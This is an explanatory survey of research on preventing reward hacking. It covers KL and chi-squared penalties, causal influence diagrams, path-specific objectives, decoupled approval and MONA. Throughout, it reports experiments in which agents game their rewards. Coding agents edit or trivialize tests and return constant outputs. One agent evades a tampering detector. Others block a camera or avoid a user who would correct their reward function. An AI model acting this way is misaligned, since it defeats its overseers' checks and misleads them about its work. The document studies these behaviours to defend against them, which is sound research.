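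If no single output can do much harm, 1% may be tolerable. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that if the reference policy rarely hacks, a small KL divergence implies a small probability of hacking. A KL limit of 0.1 nats lets a policy raise its hacking rate from 0.1% to almost 4%, or from 10% to about 26%.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study proxy rewards that can overrate an output by any amount. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. A quantity is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding $t$ eventually falls more slowly than every exponential $e^{-at}$ with $a > 0$. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while its KL divergence from the reference policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

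The proof constructs such a policy. Pick a constant $c$ and a high threshold $t$. Raise the total probability of outputs that score above $t$ to $c/t$, and scale all other outputs down slightly to compensate. The boosted outputs contribute at least $(c/t) \times t = c$ to the average proxy reward. For large $t$, their cost in KL divergence is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}.$$

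With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence from the trusted policy shrinks to zero as $t$ rises. The table gives this divergence for $c = 10$, first for a heavy tail with $\bar F(t) = t^{-3}$ and then for a light one with $\bar F(t) = e^{-t}$.

| Threshold $t$ | New chance of exceeding it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
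| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the last row, one output in 100,000 adds at least 10 to the average proxy reward. With a heavy tail, this change adds very little KL divergence, so a KL penalty hardly discourages it. If the true reward is light-tailed, such a small divergence can hardly change its average, and the policy does no better than the reference policy despite its high proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They extend the result to language models, whose next-token probabilities can reproduce any reweighting of complete texts.

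The theorem shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues note that training may not reach one. In the last row, the reference policy would produce a boosted output about once in $10^{18}$ attempts, so ordinary sampling would almost certainly never find one to reinforce. Outputs in the middle of the tail seem a more realistic worry.

### When errors have light tails

This trick stops working when the tail is light. Kwa and colleagues prove that a limit on KL divergence then limits the average proxy reward, and that the possible gain shrinks to zero along with the divergence. They also prove that if the error and the true reward are light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the best policy's true reward without limit.

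The assumption that the proxy's errors are independent of true reward matters a great deal. Suppose true reward follows a bell curve and the proxy makes large errors only on mediocre outputs, those with a true reward between −1 and 1. The highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from mediocre outputs, so selecting for high scores leaves the average true reward at 1 or below. Kwa and colleagues expect real reward models to violate independence, and suspect that this is why optimizing them too hard lowers true reward.

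They also examined two open reward models and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They then searched for text that this model would overrate. A policy that produced the best example 1% of the time would have been about 13 nats from the trusted policy, and its average reward would have risen by less than 0.03. This is reassuring about those models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

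A reward with an upper limit cannot have a heavy upper tail, so the theorem does not apply to a coding agent that earns 1 for passing tests and 0 otherwise. Such an agent can still hack its reward. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the agent in the earlier example still edited tests about 96% of the time. Capping a reward can also introduce new errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to seek gains or avoid losses beyond the cap.

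*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) changes the penalty from KL to a Rényi divergence. Under a KL penalty, the weight the best policy gives an output grows exponentially with the output's reward. Under the Rényi penalty, it grows only as a power of the reward, which gives guarantees even when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed.

### A lower bound from correlated rewards

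Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee in a different way. They call a proxy $r$-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is $r > 0$ across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. In one of their examples, a few self-driving cars share a simulated highway with human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes while everyone drives normally. When the self-driving cars were trained on average speed, they blocked the on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the highway but left the drivers behind them waiting indefinitely.

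Laidlaw and colleagues count an optimized policy as reward hacking only if it earns less true reward than the reference policy. Skalse and colleagues define hackability much more broadly, requiring only that the proxy and true rewards rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders.

To state the bound, scale each policy's discounted visit counts so that they sum to one, and write the result as $\mu_\pi$. The chi-squared divergence between the trained and reference policies is

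$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\left(\mu_\pi(s,a) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\right)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}.$$

Dividing by $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ heavily penalizes a policy for often visiting what the reference policy rarely visits. For the once-in-a-billion output raised to 1%, the KL divergence is 0.15, but the chi-squared divergence is about 100,000. In the heavy-tail column of the table above, KL falls toward zero as the threshold rises, while chi-squared increases from about 10,000 to 100 million.

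The proof is short. Measure each reward in standard deviations from its average under the reference policy, and write the results as $Z$ for the true reward and $\tilde Z$ for the proxy. The leftover error is $e = \tilde Z - rZ$. Under the reference policy, $e$ averages zero and has variance $1 + r^2 - 2r^2 = 1 - r^2$. Moving to the trained policy changes its average by $\sum (\mu_\pi - \mu_{\text{ref}})\,e$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits that change to $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}$. Since the proxy gain equals $r$ times the true gain plus the change in $e$,

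$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

If $r = 0.8$ and $\chi^2 = 0.25$, errors can account for at most 0.3 standard deviations of proxy gain. A policy that gains 0.4 standard deviations on the proxy must therefore gain at least $0.1/0.8 = 0.125$ on the true reward. If $r = 0.4$, errors could account for 0.46, so the same proxy gain does not guarantee any improvement in the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) calculates the exact worst case over all true rewards with a given correlation, which raises the guaranteed gain in the first example to 0.14.

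### Why a penalty on actions is not enough

Replacing KL with chi-squared does not rule out reward hacking if the penalty still compares only the actions two policies choose in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for each penalty in a very broad class of this kind, including KL and chi-squared, there is an environment where a policy can improve the penalized proxy reward while earning less true reward than the reference policy.

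Their proof uses an agent that starts in a good state and can move to a bad one it can never leave. Suppose the chance of moving to the bad state at each step is 1% under the reference policy and 2% under the trained policy, and the discount factor is 0.99. The KL divergence between the two policies' action choices in the good state is only about 0.004 nats, but the good state's share of discounted time falls from a half to about a third. As the discount factor approaches 1 and both chances shrink in proportion to its distance from 1, the penalty on action choices approaches zero, while the loss of time in the good state hardly changes. A penalty based on the states each policy visits measures that loss directly.

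This problem does not arise in ordinary RLHF. Each prompt leads to a single answer, so comparing actions is equivalent to comparing visits. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two comparisons to diverge as language models act over many turns or use tools.

### Experiments with the chi-squared penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five settings, the first of which is the traffic simulator. In the second, the policy sets pandemic restrictions, and the proxy leaves out the political damage they cause. In the third, the policy gives insulin to diabetic patients, and the proxy is based mainly on the insulin's price. The fourth is a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes but also earns proxy reward for standing where all of them appear watered. The fifth is a chatbot, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The table gives the median true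 reward over five training runs, and higher is better.

| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
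| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

Without a penalty, every policy did far worse than its reference policy. The KL penalty on actions prevented most of the damage, but in the pandemic and insulin settings it brought essentially no improvement over the reference policy. The chi-squared penalty on visits did better than the KL penalty in every setting, though only slightly for the chatbot.

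These results make all the penalties look somewhat better than they would in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose each penalty's strength by looking at the true reward, which designers could not do. The formula sets the strength from $r$, but $r$ also depends on the true reward, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose $r$.

Visits are also harder to compare than actions. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to tell the two policies' visits apart and estimated the divergence from its outputs. The theorem assumes that the trained policy only goes where the reference policy sometimes goes, since nothing constrains the true reward elsewhere. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained this way sometimes broke that assumption because the second network was trained too little to detect the violations. Training it more thoroughly greatly reduced the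 problem.

### Dependence on the reference policy

All of these bounds compare the trained policy with the reference policy, so they guarantee little if the reference policy is bad. They also guarantee less if it already hacks occasionally. In Ward and colleagues' experiment, one hack rose from 1.6% of answers to about 26%, a factor of 16. A quantilizer with $q = 0.06$ could produce the same increase without violating its bound. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* similarly notes that KL penalties need a reference policy that performs well, and it focuses on tasks where designers don't have one.

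Even with a good reference policy, the bounds restrict improvements along with hacks. A quantilizer can never use a strategy missing from its trusted distribution, however good, and the chi-squared guarantee does not cover such a strategy either. Even among familiar strategies, the guarantee can be too conservative to be useful. For every correlation $r$ between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where some policy beats the reference policy on both rewards, but the lower bound never rises above zero.

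The amount of improvement lost seems to vary a lot between tasks. The chi-squared penalty allowed about 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the insulin setting, but about 11% in the pandemic setting, perhaps because the best pandemic policies look very different from the reference policy.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, try to avoid this trade-off by doing without a reference policy. Their agent forecasts how it would behave with and without learning from a new experience. It discards the experience if learning from it would lead to a policy that scores lower on its current estimate of future reward. In seven simulated tasks, the agent did about as well as one trained on the true reward. It still needs a trusted initial set of experiences that contains no hacks.

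## Causal analysis of which routes to reward an agent can use

A KL or chi-squared penalty limits how far a policy moves, regardless of how the new behaviour earns reward. Designers often object to only one way of earning it. For example, a company may want its recommendation system to get more clicks by finding posts that users like, but not by changing what users like. Causal influence diagrams show these routes separately and help designers work out which ones an agent could exploit. The designers can then change the training objective so that it no longer rewards the agent for using the unwanted route.

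### Drawing the routes

A causal influence diagram is a set of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. Some variables are decisions, which the agent makes. Others are utilities, which the agent maximizes (here, the proxy reward). The rest describe the world. An arrow means that one variable may directly affect another, except that an arrow into a decision marks something the agent can observe before it acts. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use the example of a system that chooses posts to maximize clicks. Its choice affects clicks by two routes:

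$$\text{posts} \to \text{clicks} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{posts} \to \text{tastes} \to \text{clicks}.$$

A comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) gives a numerical example of such a case. The system suggests up to five posts, one at a time, and the user leaves after the first one they don't click. Users click a cat post 50% of the time and a panda post 40% of the time, but anyone who clicks one panda post becomes so fond of pandas that they click every later one. Showing only cat posts gets about 0.97 clicks on average (0.5 + 0.25 + …), while showing only panda posts gets 2 (0.4 × 5). A system that maximizes clicks will therefore show pandas, even though users initially prefer cats.

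### When controlling a variable pays

An agent has a control incentive on a variable if influencing it is a means to more reward. We can test whether the agent has this incentive on the user's tastes by keeping the five panda posts but giving the user the tastes they would have had after seeing cat posts. Expected clicks then fall from 2 to about 0.66, so most of the reward depends on the change in tastes.

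The formal definition makes the same comparison. Let $X_d$ be the value that variable $X$ would take if the agent chose $d$, and let $U_{X_d}$ be the utility when $X$ takes that value but the agent's actual choice still has all its other effects. There is a control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy, some alternative $d$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U],$$

where both averages take into account what the agent has observed.

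Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows a control incentive on $X$ if and only if it contains a directed path from the action to the utility that passes through $X$. If no path leads from the action to $X$, then $X_d$ is the same for every $d$. If no path leads from $X$ to the utility, changing $X$ does not affect the utility. In both cases the two averages are equal. They also show that whenever a path does run from the action through $X$ to the utility, one can choose the relationships between the variables so that the averages differ. A diagram can therefore rule out a control incentive, but it cannot establish one or measure its strength, because an arrow only means that an effect is possible.

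An earlier definition, in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), depended only on whether control over a variable would be useful. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, point out that under this definition a chess program has an incentive to control whether its opponent resigns at once, even if it cannot make that happen. The newer definition requires that the agent's action can affect the variable. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) connects this to intention by showing that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome lies on a path from its decision to its utility. *MONA* (2025) uses the same criterion to prove a theorem about training on a short horizon.

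The coding agent's edits can affect its reward through the test files. Designers can break this path in two places. Making the test files read-only removes the arrow from the agent's edits to the test files. Grading the code against a clean copy of the tests removes the arrow from the test files to the reward, so the agent can still edit the files but gains nothing by it.

Tastes are harder to make read-only, so Everitt and colleagues remove the later arrow. They suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. That model would predict 0.97 clicks for the cat posts and 0.66 for the panda posts, so the recommender would show cats. To keep the model from learning the effects of earlier posts, they propose training it on posts offered one at a time. According to the comment that introduced the pandas, this would leave much less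 usable data and could make recommendations a lot worse.

### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends this approach to agents that act over many steps. Jessica Taylor described an earlier form in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016) and credited the idea to Chris Olah. In one of her examples, an agent maximizes its reward signal but ignores any effect it has on that signal through the source code of the program that computes it.

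The method of Farquhar and colleagues has five steps:

1. Split the state of the world into a delicate part $Z$ and a robust part $S$. A variable is delicate if it is hard to write a good reward for it and if deliberate influence on it could easily do harm. For the recommender, tastes are delicate, while users' loyalty to the service is robust.
2. Choose a default action $\bar a$, such as showing cat posts, and a policy for the steps that follow.
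3. Work out how the delicate part would develop after the default action. Call the result $Z_{\bar a}$.
4. Score each candidate action $a$ by the reward it would bring if the robust part responded to $a$ but the delicate part followed $Z_{\bar a}$.
5. Train the agent to choose the action with the highest score.

The objective changes from $\mathbb{E}[U_a]$, the expected utility of action $a$, to $\mathbb{E}[U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}]$. The agent still gets credit for posts that suit the user's tastes, but not for changing those tastes.

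The incentive disappears because $Z_{\bar a}$ depends on the default, not on the candidate. The agent scores every candidate using the same tastes, so it cannot raise the score by choosing posts that change them. In the diagram for the new objective, no path leads from the action to $Z$, either directly or through $S$, so no path runs from the action to the reward through $Z$. By the theorem, there is then no control incentive. This holds for any default, as long as the forecast of $Z$ does not depend on the action the agent is evaluating.

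Some defaults are more useful than others. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to simulate what would happen under a trusted policy. If designers cannot do this, they can use a rule for how the delicate part usually changes, or assume it stays as it is now.

Suppose an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent would have to push them into a river to get through. An ordinary agent pushes the person. If the designers treat the person's position as delicate and score the agent as if that position never changes, the short route is worth 0, so the agent takes the long one.

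If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way and collects 10. The objective gives it no reason to push the person in or pull them out. A penalty on side effects, by contrast, would reward the agent for keeping the person where they were. This difference may be an advantage when the agent could affect people's tastes, since people also change their minds for good reasons, and a system with an incentive to keep their tastes fixed could interfere.

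### A simulated news service

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulation from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). In the simulation, several types of user visit a news service, and a small neural network predicts which type of article each visitor will click. Showing users a topic always makes them more interested in it. Users who see articles they like also visit more often, so they become a larger share of the audience. The network can therefore become more accurate either by predicting better or by making its audience easier to predict.

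Ordinary training doesn't exploit the second route. Each update uses only the error on the current click, so it does not reinforce a recommendation for making later clicks more predictable. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden, because the route still exists but the learning algorithm does not respond to it.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs 20 networks side by side and every ten steps replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest. A network whose past recommendations have made its users more predictable now scores better and gets copied. Accuracy rose faster, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only in networks with more than 60% accuracy. Changing the optimization procedure was enough to make the open route affect the results, even though the performance measure stayed the same.

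They tried to close this route by rotating the networks among separate copies of the environment, so that a network would rarely benefit from users it had changed. This worked well in two simpler tests but not in the news simulation.

Farquhar and colleagues ran a version with 10 types of user and 10 types of article for 2,000 steps, and repeated it with 100 random seeds. They treated interests as delicate and loyalty as robust, and changed the score that decides which networks to copy. They compared three ways of filling in the users' interests for this score:

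| Default | Interests used in the score |
|---|---|
| Fixed state | The interests users had at the start |
| Rule for the state | Interests that drift slightly toward each user's favourite topic at every step |
| Trusted policy | Interests as they would have developed under random recommendations |

All three reduced the change in interests compared with ordinary population-based training, and the trusted policy reduced it slightly more. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, and loyalty changed about as fast as before, as the researchers wanted. The extra computation added less than 15% to training time. Rotating the networks slowed the change in interests at first but led to more of it by the end, because it eventually made the networks more accurate.

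Users' interests still changed under every method. Even random recommendations changed them somewhat, because the simulation makes users more interested in whatever they see. An accurate recommender shows users the same topics more often, so it changes their interests more, whether or not it has an incentive to do so.

### Influence without an incentive

Removing a control incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already withstand influence from many directions. The users' interests in the simulation are clearly unstable. A single harmful case can show that a state is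 unstable, but proving that a state is stable is much harder.

Armstrong and Gorman describe a more troubling case, in which the delicate variable is correlated with something the agent is still allowed to influence. In their example, a mobile game chooses opponents for new players to sell them items. Losing to someone with a flashy sword makes players overrate that sword, and the designers want to remove the system's incentive to cause this. But the match also teaches players how the game works, which affects what they buy. If the designers hold only the players' opinions of the items fixed, the system can still profit from what players learn about the game.

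The panda example can show how this restores the unwanted behaviour. Suppose a panda post also teaches users who the pandas are, and that this alone raises their chance of clicking the next one from 40% to 70%. The designers hold fondness for pandas at its default but overlook knowledge. Five panda posts now score about 1.11, against 0.97 for the cats. The system goes back to showing pandas because of the clicks it gains through users' knowledge, and it changes their tastes as much as before, although it has no control incentive on fondness.

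One of the *Agent Incentives* researchers replied that the absence of a control incentive does not protect a variable from side effects. They had renamed the concept "instrumental control incentive" to make that clearer. Armstrong answered that correlation makes the problem worse than an ordinary side effect, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the protected variable. The numbers in the panda example support this, since an observer seeing only the recommendations could not tell the two systems apart.

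### Why the objective needs a causal model

Designers also have to estimate what would have happened under the default. Experiments can provide this estimate for effects within a single time step, but Farquhar and colleagues explain that they generally cannot do so over several steps.

Suppose a good recommendation today brings a user back tomorrow, and tomorrow's visit changes the user's tastes. The objective counts the clicks from that visit, so computing it requires knowing what happens if the user returns. It also requires knowing the tastes the user would have had under the default action, when they might not have returned. No experiment can observe the same user both returning and staying away. Randomly splitting users into two groups does not help, because the answer depends on how the two outcomes are related within one person.

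Designers therefore need a causal model, or assumptions strong enough to replace one. In the news simulation, the researchers could compute the missing outcomes because they had the rules by which interests change, but a real news service does not have those rules. A poor forecast could make the agent choose badly, but it would not bring back the control incentive as long as the forecast does not depend on the action being evaluated.

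Designers also have to draw the right causal diagram, at least partly measure the delicate variables, and decide which variables count as delicate. Farquhar and colleagues call deciding what is delicate a complicated ethical decision. It raises a problem similar to the one in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proofs, where designers could protect only the attributes they thought to list.

### Rating an action the agent did not take

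Some earlier safety proposals remove arrows from the same kind of diagram. One is decoupled approval, which Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) developed in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. A supervisor rates each action, taking its later consequences into account, but the agent can tamper with the channel that carries the ratings. In ordinary training, an action that corrupts the channel also corrupts its own rating.

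Decoupled approval draws two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out one, and the supervisor rates the other, called the query. Training then makes the query more or less likely according to its rating. The action taken may still corrupt the feedback channel, but the query has no effect on whether that happens, so it affects the recorded rating only through the supervisor's judgement.

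Suppose an agent can either do its task, which the supervisor rates 1, or press a button, which the supervisor rates 0 but which adds 10 to the next rating sent. It does each half the time. Under ordinary training, the task earns 1 and the button earns 10, so training favours the button. Under decoupled approval, the button adds 10 to half of all ratings, regardless of which action is being rated. The task then averages 6 and the button averages 5, so training favours the task by 1 point, the same margin as in the supervisor's original ratings.

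The general proof is almost as short. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the honest rating of query $k$ in state $s$, and let $c$ be the amount that tampering adds. Because $c$ depends on the action taken and not on the query, the average policy-gradient update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big].$$

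The last factor is zero, since the probabilities of all queries always sum to one. On average, tampering has no effect on the update.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where the agent collects apples. The world stores each reward or rating as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. The approval agents in the table use policy gradients.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
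|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards the agent cannot touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The drop from 78% to 18% reflects several changes, since the approval agents optimize only their next rating and those ratings already account for later consequences. The drop from 18% to 6% comes from decoupling alone and brings tampering down to the level of an agent with nothing to gain from it. With another learning algorithm, Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. Each figure is an average over only two training runs, and the ratings came from a network trained on the true rewards, so they were better than most human supervisors could provide.

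The penalty failed because the agent learned to evade the detector, which had caught every case of tampering by a separate agent trained without it. The penalized agent learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and it tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes. The penalty still let the agent gain reward from any tampering the detector missed, whereas decoupling removed the incentive to tamper without having to detect it.

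The proof assumes that tampering changes every rating by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues consider this too strong for many real settings, because some actions might raise only their own ratings. If the button added 10 only to ratings of button-pressing, the average rating for pressing it would be 10 times the probability that the agent presses it. Training would favour the button if the agent already pressed it more than 10% of the time, and the task otherwise. Decoupled approval may therefore still work when tampering starts out rare. It is also harder for supervisors, who have to judge actions whose results they never see.

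### Scoring plans with the current reward function

The reward function is part of the world, often a program on a computer that the agent could reach. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues write $\Theta_t$ for the reward function in use at time $t$ in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). An ordinary agent maximizes the sum of $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$ over future steps, so it can gain by changing later reward functions. Under current-reward optimization, an idea they trace to Schmidhuber, an agent planning at time $k$ scores every future it considers with its current reward function, maximizing the sum of $R(S_t; \Theta_k)$. In the causal diagram, this removes the arrows from later reward functions to the rewards in the agent's plan.

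They illustrate the effect with a grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also change the reward function by stepping on certain tiles.

| Agent | Effect on the reward function | What it gathers |
|---|---|---|
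| Ordinary | Makes it pay for both | Rocks and diamonds |
| Current reward, with plans that expect later actions to follow any new reward function | Avoids the user, so the mistake remains | Rocks |
| Current reward, with plans that assume later actions follow the present one | Lets the user correct it | Diamonds |

The agent that avoids the user does so because one path through the reward function remains. If the user corrects the function, the agent will later gather diamonds, which count against it under its current function. Removing one arrow ended the incentive to inflate the reward but created an incentive to resist correction. The agent that gathers diamonds ignores the remaining path too, because it plans as if a new reward function would never change its later behaviour. It therefore has no reason to resist the user or to protect its reward function from accidents.

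These results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's behaviour. If other people can inspect the reward function, the agent might gain by changing it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

In Farquhar and colleagues' terms, the reward function is the delicate part of the state, and current-reward optimization holds it at its present value. Decoupled approval fills in the state of the rating channel with a separate sample from the agent's own policy. Neither method improves the judgement behind the reward. The agent in the grid world would gather rocks instead of diamonds if the user did not correct its reward function.

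## Experiments that shorten the optimization horizon

A coding agent that loosens a test benefits only several steps later, when code that should have failed passes. Designers can remove this incentive without listing any delicate variables by training each action only on its immediate reward. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed this approach in *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

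The team distinguishes hacks by how many steps they need. A single-step hack is one undesired action that earns a high reward. A multi-step hack needs at least two actions, none of which would earn the reward alone. MONA targets only multi-step hacks.

### Training each action on its own reward

In state $s_i$, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action $a_i$ with the highest total of present and expected future reward:

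$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\Big].$$

Myopic optimization drops the sum and keeps only $r(s_i, a_i)$, which is the same as setting the discount factor $\gamma$ to zero.

Suppose the coding agent has two steps. In the first, it can loosen a test, write a script that reproduces the bug, or do nothing. In the second, it submits a patch and earns a reward of 1 if the tests pass. The patch passes 50% of the time after doing nothing, 80% after writing the script and 100% after loosening the test. Ordinary training favours loosening the test. Myopic training gives all three first-step options a reward of 0, so it reinforces neither loosening the test nor writing the script.

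MONA therefore adds an approval reward. An overseer, either a person or another model, rates how useful each action seems for the rest of the task, and the agent maximizes

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval. If the overseer gives the script 0.3 and the loosened test 0, the agent learns to write the script. The overseer has to rate the action without observing where it leads.

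This follows Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents, which would choose the actions their overseer rates most highly instead of pursuing outcomes directly. Such an agent can still surprise its overseer. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah note in a post announcing *MONA* that it could propose a new strategy and explain why it should work. But it cannot learn from experience that a seemingly pointless action proves useful ten steps later.

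The change to the training code is small. In most of their experiments, the researchers split each recorded episode into one-step episodes, added the approval reward where the environment did not already supply it, and ran the usual policy-gradient update.

### Which incentives remain

*MONA* uses the path criterion for control incentives to identify what the agent can gain by influencing. Under ordinary training, an action affects all later states, and each state affects a reward that counts toward the agent's objective. The agent therefore has a control incentive on every later state and reward.

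Under MONA, only two kinds of path end in something the agent maximizes:

$$\text{action} \to \text{immediate state} \to \text{immediate reward}, \qquad \text{action} \to \text{immediate state} \to \text{approval}.$$

Theorem 3.1 states that a MONA agent has a control incentive on the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval, but not on any later state or reward. The agent can therefore still gain by making a bad edit look good to the overseer, but not by setting up a later edit to earn more than it should.

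The theorem describes incentives, and the researchers state that it does not guarantee behaviour. A short-sighted agent can set up a multi-step hack by accident if each step towards it also looks good at the time. For example, an overseer might approve removing a slow test because it speeds up development, and a later patch might then pass because that test is gone. An agent may also have picked up its own goals earlier in training and pursue them over many steps, although MONA does not reward this.

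### Agents that write their own tests

The most realistic test of MONA's effect on coding used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. The agent read a short Python problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote a solution that it could check only against those tests. A frozen language model scored each test for validity and correctness, but not for whether the tests covered the problem. The solution's reward was the fraction of the agent's tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length.

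The agent can exploit these rewards by writing trivial tests. Ten varied, correct tests and ten copies of one trivial, correct test both earn the full test-writing reward of 0.1. Suppose the agent's code would pass 70% of the varied tests and all of the trivial ones. Ignoring the length penalty, the varied tests would earn 0.8 in total and the trivial tests 1.1, so ordinary training favours trivial tests. When training the test-writing step, MONA counts only the 0.1 that either set earns in that step, so it favours neither.

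*MONA* trained on 649 problems, held back 500 for evaluation, and ran each method with ten random seeds. Both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the code also reinforced the choice of tests.

Ordinary training produced higher measured reward than MONA, but its solutions did worse on high-quality tests that the agent never saw. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent responded to a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and then submitting a function that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent solved the same problem by calling Python's sorting function. Later in training, the ordinary agent consistently repeated one test ten times and submitted a function that returned a constant.

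The ordinary agent's tests became narrower before the hack was visible in the training curves. One problem was to capitalize the first and last letter of every word. The ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tried full sentences, single letters and a string containing only a space. A developer judging by measured reward would have preferred the ordinary agent throughout training.

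Two features of the design limit what this result shows. The researchers told the model that it was a "bad programmer" and should write incorrect solutions, because it already coded too well for training to improve it much. They believe this affected its exploration in subtle ways. The approval reward also ignored test coverage, so it gave the agent no reason to write varied tests. The MONA agent's better tests therefore probably came from habits the model already had, which MONA left unchanged and ordinary training gradually removed. A model that initially wrote trivial tests might have kept doing so under MONA.

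The result also distinguishes MONA from process supervision, in which an overseer rates each step of the agent's work. The ordinary agent received step ratings too, but it learned to write tests that satisfied the rater and also made the next step easy.

### A camera that the agent can block

The second environment is a small grid containing an agent, two boxes and a hole. The designers want the agent to push only one box into the hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 per step, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box entering the hole. The agent can block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole undetected, and then push in the first. An intended solution of 10 steps would earn 0.9, while a hack of 20 steps would earn 1.8. The true reward subtracts 1 for the second box instead of adding 1, so the hack's true return would be −0.2.

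This environment is simple enough to vary the horizon directly. With accurate approval, an agent that optimized one step ahead solved the task as intended, while agents with long horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers added random noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, though it hacked less than with very noisy approval.

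The longest safe horizon depends on how long the hack takes. In a version with four boxes, the researchers varied the number needed to block the camera from one to three. The more boxes the hack required, the further ahead the agent could optimize without finding it. Designers of a real system would not know the length of its shortest hack, so they would have to guess a safe horizon conservatively.

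The researchers also trained neural networks in the grid with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, and averaged ten runs of each method. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from the data they released:

| Training | Hacked | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

These figures confirm the original result from its own data, and are not an independent rerun.

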